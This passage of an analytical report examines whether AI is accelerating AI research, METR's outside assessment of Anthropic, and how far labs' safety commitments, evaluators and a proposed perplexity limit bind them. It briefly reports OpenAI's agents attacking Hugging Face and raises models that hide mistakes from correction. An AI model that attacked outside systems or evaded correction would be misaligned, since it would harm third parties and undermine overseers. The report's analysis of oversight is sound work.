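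Marcus's point about what the statement would require Anthropic to give up is harder to answer. Anthropic said it expected to pause only if its rivals verifiably did, so it would give up nothing unless they agreed. Its later delay in pretraining a new model suggests some willingness to slow down alone, but the delay was far less than a pause. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, was more hopeful. He thought a coordinated slowdown was less far-fetched than it would have seemed shortly before, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis had all moved towards more thorough review of new models.

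A declaration would be more convincing if it came with a sacrifice, as in the two-laboratory game. Jeremy Howard's proposal for the leading laboratory would require one. It also matters where a company makes the declaration, because investors can sue over a seriously misleading statement in a prospectus, while a blog post usually carries much less legal risk.

### Whether limits are open to the same objections

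Committing to a limit avoids most of the problem of authority. A company that promises not to let AI train its own successor needs nobody's permission to restrict what it does with its own computers. Public opinion also fits limits better than destinations. Everyone in the 64% from the 2025 survey chose either a ban or a condition, and a laboratory could adopt the Statement on Superintelligence, which is itself a limit with two conditions. The objection applies again when a laboratory tries to set limits for others, as OpenAI did when it proposed an industry-wide cap on AI's intelligence.

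Ignorance is also less of an obstacle to setting a limit. A company can recognise that it couldn't undo a step even if it doesn't know what the best society would be like, and a promise to avoid a particular disaster is close to what Popper recommended. The company does have to decide where the limit goes, but if it doesn't know, it can set one just beyond its present systems and move it as the evidence improves.

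Some limits could become targets. If laboratories all promised to stop at a certain test score, they might race to just below it. A destination does this harm only if rivals shouldn't hurry towards it, as with a plan to build an automated researcher by a set date. OpenAI's aim of keeping power over AI decentralised would do no harm if every competitor copied it.

The suspicion that a commitment is just advertising applies to limits at least as much as to destinations, because a company can sound responsible by refusing to do something it can't yet do. OpenAI's November pledge doesn't restrict what it does until it can build superintelligence. By contrast, a promise to hold back the next model until outside evaluators accept the safety evidence could delay a product within months, and outsiders would soon find out whether the company meant it.

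## How much AI is speeding up AI research

If AI gives researchers a steady boost, companies and governments may have years to work out where automation should stop, but they could have much less time than past progress suggests if each gain makes the next one arrive sooner. By November 2026, outside researchers had good evidence of a boost at one company, Anthropic, but people still disagreed about whether the acceleration could sustain itself.

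### A model of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that economists use for research in general. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that *A* doubles when a laboratory can get the same result with half the computing power. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

where *E* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The number λ (lambda) is the return to effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The number β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, a doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by about a quarter unless effort increases.

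Now suppose AI supplies all the effort. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year:

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
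|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 13% less | The same | 15% more |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| All ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |

In the first column, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so something the equation leaves out, such as the supply of electricity, would have to slow the process before then. An accelerating loop can still start gradually, since the second doubling is only about seven weeks shorter than the first.

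The ratio λ/β is the return to research effort that Chan and his co-authors called *r*. Their central estimates, 1.2 to 1.9, are all above 1, the boundary for acceleration, and the first column's value is 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues use 1 because they estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

### When experiments run short of computing power

The table assumes that research effort grows as fast as the software improves. But automated researchers need computing power both to run and to do experiments, so a laboratory with a million of them and no spare chips could test very few of their ideas.

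Suppose effort depends equally on researchers and experiments, so that *E* is the square root of their product, and the computing power for experiments stays fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises effort by only 41%. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the growth rate varies as *A*^(0.3−0.4), and each doubling of *A* takes 7% longer than the last. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, extra researchers add nothing, and each doubling takes 32% longer. In both cases, the shortage of computing power turns an accelerating loop into a slowing one, even though the AI is just as able and ideas are no harder to find.

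Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. They also cite an attempt to use changes in the relative prices of labour and experimental computing to measure how easily labour can replace computing, but the results were inconclusive.

Discoveries may also need larger training runs to be fully useful. Another cited study found that new methods improved the efficiency of initial training by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scales, but only about 1.5 times at small ones. If this difference is inherent to the technology, a laboratory could discover excellent methods and have to wait for chips to use them. The difference could also exist because laboratories expected more chips each year and so had little reason to search for methods that work well without more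 chips.

The world's supply of chips is still growing quickly, and better models bring in money to buy more, so a shortage needn't stop AI research from speeding up. The pace would depend on how quickly people can build chip factories and power stations, which takes years and is hard to hide.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in the number of researchers, the supply of chips or other outside inputs. A laboratory could test for this by multiplying three numbers: the return to research, the extra research effort that a more capable model provides, and the extra capability that better software provides. If the product is above 1, the acceleration can sustain itself.

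They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. They put the return to research at about 1, and the effect of software on capability at about 6.5 in their units. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point ahead of Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least about 15% more productive.

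They have almost no direct evidence on whether it did, so they use an average over a longer period. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if the true gain was twofold, it is about 4% per point.

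With the 9% figure, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56, so any gain in software leads to a further gain 56% as large, which leads to another 56% as large as that, and so on. Including the original gain, the total is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times the original. So a loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still more than double the long-run pace of software progress, as long as outside inputs keep growing. If those inputs stopped growing, progress would gradually fade.

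The total rises steeply as the loop gets stronger, from five times the original gain at a strength of 0.8 to ten times at 0.9. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop has been getting stronger, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he estimated that the loop was 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he means strength in the same sense, his estimate corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would raise the long-run pace by only 11 to 25%. Both estimates put the loop below the threshold, but Naam's implies that AI has so far done little to speed up progress.

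Even a loop that crossed the threshold might not stay above it. AI helps most with tasks that are easy to check, and some of these can only be improved a little. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, no improvement can more than double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the tasks AI can't help with slow it down again. AI could also become much better at mathematics and at improving AI software while making little difference to most of the economy.

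### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday measures labour. An agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug adds as much to the figure as one that makes a discovery in the same time. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips are expensive and have other uses, so this growth is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable, but poor evidence of how much the agents speed up discoveries.

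Anthropic reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though it admitted that this figure overstated the real gain. According to company figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

An eightfold increase in code produces a smaller increase in research. In a standard economic model where code accounts for half of the value of research and nothing else changes, research increases by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If code accounts for a third, research doubles. Kwa (2026) tried several such models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, provided that each line of code was worth as much as before. Thomas Kwa works at METR (Model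 Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI models, but he presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

Staff surveys give the largest estimates of the speedup and are the least reliable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the survey question behind the fourfold figure and how long respondents spent answering it. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised another staff survey for its sample size, its wording and the coarseness of its questions. METR (2026) also runs its own surveys, and considers their most serious problem to be that people struggle with complex numerical questions.

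People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. AI has improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its own AI research and development is automated. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and the index counts tasks without weighting them by how much they improve the model. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). In practice, Claude also helps people with much of the rest.

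Anthropic's public estimates of its overall speed were more cautious. Its August risk report said that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic was less confident in this than before, because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests. Its system cards, which describe the testing of each new model, also reported no sustained doubling in speed. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7 times.

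### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the most detailed outside study of these questions so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

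METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

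The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Reasonable alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own scores are the better guide.

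Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more reasons why the estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in speed, though someone looking only at public models could argue for it.

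A faster rise in scores could have causes other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the ECI, linked an earlier acceleration to models that reason in words, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered that the jump with Mythos might be due to chance, or to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat.

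METR could check the last of these explanations with data that outsiders don't have. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. If that 80% is a share of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

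That attribution is the most important part of the study for judging the loop, and the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that there were also some disagreements within METR's team.

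McCandlish's second reason is fair, since a public account of what speeds up AI research could shorten the time available for safety work. But Anthropic could show the evidence privately to a second group of outside experts, who could say whether they agreed with METR. Until then, the public can see much of the benchmark analysis but has only one organisation's judgement on the causes.

METR seems to have been willing to contradict its host, Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the gap by describing the private version of the report. There, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just below two. Anthropic wrote that a speed-up above two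 was plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety rules contain an early warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed low catastrophic risks, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the new assessment and thought they had crossed it.

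METR's finding surprised its own team, which hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The result is therefore unlikely to simply reflect what METR hoped to find. But it isn't independent of Cunningham and colleagues' analysis, since Tom Cunningham and one of his co-authors also work at METR.

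If most of the acceleration comes from AI, METR's result fits a loop strength near 0.56 much better than Naam's 0.1 to 0.2, because a loop that weak can't come close to doubling the pace. But one year of acceleration is poor evidence of the long-run rate, because a new tool can bring a burst of easy gains that doesn't last.

### Agents working on open questions

Anthropic's staff use AI mainly as an assistant. Infobae reports that METR heard little about fully autonomous contributions but saw signs that these would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

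An experiment from July 2026 supports this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Because the work was unpublished, they couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

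The experiment tests whether agents can turn an open question into a finding that experts accept, as a fully autonomous loop would need to do. But it is very small. Agents that succeeded half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The original authors may also have been stricter than ordinary reviewers because they had already worked out their own approach, but they were probably the people best able to find mistakes.

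An agent that can't write a good paper alone can still speed up research. Scientists can test many more of their own ideas if agents do the engineering. Kirgis and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with METR's. It does make it less likely that a self-improvement loop without people is imminent, at least with the models available that summer.

### Why the figures disagree

The figures measure different stages of the same process. More labour leads to more output, which may lead to better software. Better software and more chips together produce more capable models. The gain usually gets smaller at each stage.

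Staff who report a sixfold gain in research effort and outsiders who measure a 1.9-fold rise in the pace of capability progress could both be right. Suppose a laboratory's computing power doubles every seven months and its software efficiency every eight, as in Lermen's model. If overall progress becomes 1.9 times as fast while computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software efficiency must be improving about 2.9 times as fast. If λ is 0.6, and ideas are no harder to find than before, that takes about six times the research effort.

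(These numbers are only an illustration. The doubling times describe the industry and not Anthropic, and nobody knows λ precisely.)

| Figure | What it measures | What it is evidence for | What it can't show about a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent workdays per human workday at OpenAI | Labour | Researchers rely heavily on agents | Whether more agents lead to more discoveries |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | Labour | AI is taking over tasks quickly | Whether the tasks that remain will hold back the rest |
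| Eight times as much code per engineer at Anthropic | Output | Writing code limits research less than it did | How much better the research is |
| Both agent-written papers rejected | Output | Agents can do the engineering and still fail at the research | How often they fail, or how later models would do |
| Progress 1.9 times as fast at Anthropic | Capability | Progress has sped up on tasks that are easy to check | Whether it would keep speeding up without more chips and staff |
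| Loop strength of about 0.56 | Self-sustaining growth | The loop was too weak on average over the past two years | How strong it is with the newest models |

The latest staff polls show how much depends on the last row. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain that staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research productivity really doubled, the loop would sustain itself unless the new model was at least about five ECI points ahead of the old one. But these were informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, and individual productivity usually rises more than a laboratory's total research output. A trial that gave some teams the newest model and others the previous one would be a much better test of whether research productivity doubled, but only the laboratories can run it.

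### How much time is left

Some commentators extend recent trends to estimate when AI research will no longer need people. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, projected from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

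These projections assume that the last tasks are as easy to automate as the first, which is doubtful when agents still struggle with open questions. They also cover only automation, and a shortage of chips could still limit the speed of research. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in the next twelve months, but it changed its view several times during the assessment and wasn't confident in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted much of the analysis behind that conclusion.

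This evidence doesn't show that a singularity is under way or coming soon, but it does show that waiting for clear evidence would be risky. In the model, the second doubling takes 10.4 months if progress is accelerating and 13.8 if it is slowing, a gap too small for measurements as uncertain as METR's to detect reliably. The gap is obvious by the fourth doubling, which takes about 8 months in the accelerating case and 18 in the slowing one, but by then the software is already eight times as efficient. In the six-times-effort example, where software efficiency doubles in under three months, an accelerating loop would reach that eightfold gain in about seven months. Laboratories would probably need longer than that to agree on tests, admit inspectors and negotiate terms with their rivals.

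## Whether laboratories' public commitments bind them

If an acceleration could leave only months to respond, the promises laboratories have already made matter more than any they might negotiate later. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given up time and money for safety, but mostly when they could choose how much and for how long. The promises that could have forced them to stop at an inconvenient moment have either been weakened or never been triggered.

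### The record since 2018

| Promise | Condition | What happened | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: stop competing with a rival and help it | A careful project with good values comes close to AGI first | OpenAI has never publicly invoked it | OpenAI alone judges the rival |
| OpenAI, 2023: a fifth of its computing power for alignment | None | The team reportedly never got it | Staff who saw the allocations |
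| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | A model needs safeguards that aren't ready | Anthropic weakened the promise in February 2026 | Anyone could read the new text, but Anthropic judged its own models |
| OpenAI, September 2026: slow or stop if the risk is unacceptable | OpenAI's own judgement | It paused training that month and shelved a model | Mainly OpenAI |
| Anthropic, September 2026: admit outside evaluators | None | Six people started by mid-October, with limits on what they could see | The evaluators |
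| Anthropic, November 2026: delay pretraining until January | Longer if safety work falls short | The delay was still running in early December | Probably the evaluators |

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 contains the most generous of these promises. If a safety-conscious rival that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. The charter says a typical condition might be a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years. By late 2026 this was no longer far-fetched, since Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI research without people would arrive by the end of 2028. OpenAI could reply that Clark's forecast isn't about AGI, or that Anthropic isn't careful enough to deserve help. Either reply might be right, but because OpenAI alone decides whether the condition is met, it can keep the promise in its charter indefinitely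 without ever acting on it.

The 2023 pledge was much more precise. OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July, to be used over four years. Ten months later, the team's two leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed people, that the team never received the promised share. Even if OpenAI had kept its word, and its total computing power had doubled every seven months, the promised amount would have fallen from 20% of the total to about 7% in those ten months.

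Anthropic's pause pledge had some effect. The company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, tied safeguards to levels of capability and promised to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter protections in place for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. But in February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and according to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new promise therefore applies mainly when Anthropic is far enough ahead to pause with little sacrifice.

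The best defence of revising such promises came before this change. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that a mature science of AI risk could take decades, so companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them, as they do with products. He suggested that critics should worry less about the lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions. (Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.)

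His argument justifies changing a commitment when a company learns more about the danger. If tests show that a threshold is in the wrong place, the company should move it. But a rival's progress is not evidence about whether a company's own model is safe. Anthropic's change therefore needs a different defence, which is that pausing alone might not make the world safer. That may be true, but it was just as true when the company made the promise in 2023.

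In June 2025, Dario Amodei argued for laws to keep companies disclosing their safety practices, because they might have less reason to do so as their models became more powerful (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*).

OpenAI did stop some work in 2026. It paused some training for two weeks in August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, less than three weeks after promising to slow or stop if the risk became unacceptable. OpenAI later said this pause came "at a real competitive cost". On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By early December OpenAI was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which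 Mowshowitz called the latest frontier model.

These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will accept a loss for safety, but weaker evidence that its promise led to them. Both followed incidents that had drawn public criticism, so OpenAI might have paused even without the promise. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. The delay did not follow an incident. Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. No earlier promise required the delay, so it shows that the company was willing to slow down but not that a commitment can bind it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*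 (2026) adds that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others.

Anthropic's loss is hard to estimate. If a rival's effective computing power doubles every 3.7 months, as in Lermen's model, it grows by about 30% in six weeks. But Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so it can start in January with better methods than it had in November. Investors didn't seem worried, since the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement.

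In the same essay, Amodei made a much larger promise. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei would notice if building it safely became impossible. As with OpenAI's charter, the promise depends on what the company believes, and the company has strong reasons to keep believing that it can continue.

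### Letting outsiders in

More than a thousand laboratory employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 open letter that asked the US government to help slow AI progress, before their employers asked for such help. Employees can't commit their companies to anything, but a laboratory would find it harder to quietly break a promise if many of its staff had publicly asked for a slower pace.

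In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compared studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models were worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies admit permanent outside evaluators, that laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

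Anthropic promised to take only the first of these steps on its own, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also backed the plan, but thought companies were more likely to withhold new capabilities from the public than to slow their research. Withholding them would do little about recursive self-improvement, since a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

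Anthropic acted on its promise within about five weeks. By 15 October six people from METR, the nonprofit that later estimated how much Anthropic had sped up, had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can remove information in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

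Anthropic has given other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will see more and can publish without permission.

Permanent access helps because outsiders who can only submit questions tend to miss problems they didn't think to ask about. Someone who works in the building can notice that a safety team has stopped meeting. But the ban on seeing model architecture could hide whether a model reasons in words that people can read or in numbers that they can't, since that depends partly on the architecture.

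Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares METR's employee-level access to regulators placing resident examiners inside the largest banks. However, Anthropic chose METR, which can only publish, whereas public regulators appoint their own examiners and can order a bank to change its practices. CNA also reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

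Under this arrangement, METR was free to contradict Anthropic publicly in its November study, but outsiders couldn't check the study's main conclusion because of what Anthropic had removed. Mowshowitz thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has fully kept the promise of employee-like access, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

### Reports, the White House accord and the law

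Evaluators inside one company can't tell a government what is happening in the others. Mowshowitz writes that Apollo Research wants compulsory reports on automation. These would help give governments that information.

How useful such reports are would depend on how they define "automated." In one laboratory, AI might write 90% of the code while people choose every experiment, and in another, AI might write half the code and choose half the experiments. Judged by share of code, the first would seem more automated, although the second is closer to running without people. A good report would separate the work AI does from the decisions it makes, and would include how often staff reject the AI's plans. It would also need an outside check, since Anthropic used its own models to produce its figure of 26%.

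Companies have so far accepted independent checks only voluntarily. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that the accord includes independent evaluations. No court can enforce the accord. It may still influence companies, because one that refused evaluators would break a commitment it had signed alongside its main competitors.

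American law can already enforce some promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices, and has often done so over broken privacy promises. California's SB 53 goes further for AI by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still change its framework, even to weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less in the legally binding framework than in a voluntary one, and Anthropic has both kinds of document.

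Amodei wants Congress to do more, and in June 2026 he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Under the proposal, the government could block or delay the deployment of these models.

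A law that covered only deployment would miss much of the self-improvement loop, which runs inside the company before anything goes on sale. In November, Amodei (2026) called for wider regulatory powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his new outline, companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the regulator could stop either. The regulator could also extend the proposed 60-to-90-day wait before a company used a powerful new model to build its successor.

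Anthropic is trying a voluntary version that lasts 14 days. During that time it won't use a new frontier-advancing model to make its successor more capable, though it can use the model for safety research once it has confirmed that doing so is safe. A simple example shows how much the length matters. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every 120 days, and each one makes research twice as fast as the model before:

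| Wait before using the new model | Research done in 120 days, in days of work at the old speed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | None |
| 14 days | 226 | 6% |
| 60 days | 180 | 25% |
| 90 days | 150 | 38% |

The loss would be smaller if each model added less. Either way, a two-week wait gives staff some time to study the new model but barely slows the self-improvement loop.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and he doesn't think complying with AI regulations should protect a company from negligence lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but doubts that audits will be backed by enforcement. Laboratories already test their models and let outsiders test them, so requiring audits would change little unless someone could act on a bad result. Amodei's outline does give the authorities that power, which would probably be its most important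 effect.

### A limit measured by perplexity

A law or agreement that stops development at a certain level needs a way to measure that level. Pachocki suggested a measure on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to promise not to pass a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

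To calculate perplexity, developers have the model go through a passage one token at a time and give every possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor scores 1, so lower is better.

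Pachocki published OpenAI's scores as log-perplexity, the average before taking the exponential. Assuming he used natural logarithms, as is usual, they convert as follows:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
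| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2 | 50% |

He prefers this measure because ordinary tests go out of date when models master them, while prediction has stayed informative through every generation of models. The measure also works whether people or AI did the research. He thinks AI could bring a sudden run of discoveries in pretraining as early as 2027, and that safety research probably wouldn't keep up.

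Publishing the figures helped OpenAI's competitors, so it was a small sacrifice. But the figures are hard to compare with other laboratories' figures, partly because scores depend on the text used in the test. OpenAI tests its models on its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and rivals can't use that code. A model trained on text similar to the test would score better than an equally capable model trained on something else. If the laboratories published a shared test, the answers could end up in their training data, so a neutral body would probably have to keep the text secret and run the test.

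Laboratories also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, and their negative log probabilities total 250 each. If one model divides the passage into 250 tokens, its average is 1 and its perplexity is 2.72. If the other uses 200 longer tokens, its average is 1.25 and its perplexity is 3.49, so it looks worse even though it predicts the passage equally well. Inspectors could avoid this by averaging over characters, which gives both models 0.25.

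Later training is a much bigger obstacle. Teaching a model to reason in words makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki admits. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. A laboratory close to a limit could also put more effort into later training, or leave some material out of pretraining and add it afterwards.

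Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't show whether a model was safe. Two models could predict text equally well while one accepted correction and the other hid its mistakes. As the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's graph, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so a laboratory can't tell from the score how dangerous a model is either. The limit only determines when a developer has to stop and run a separate safety test.

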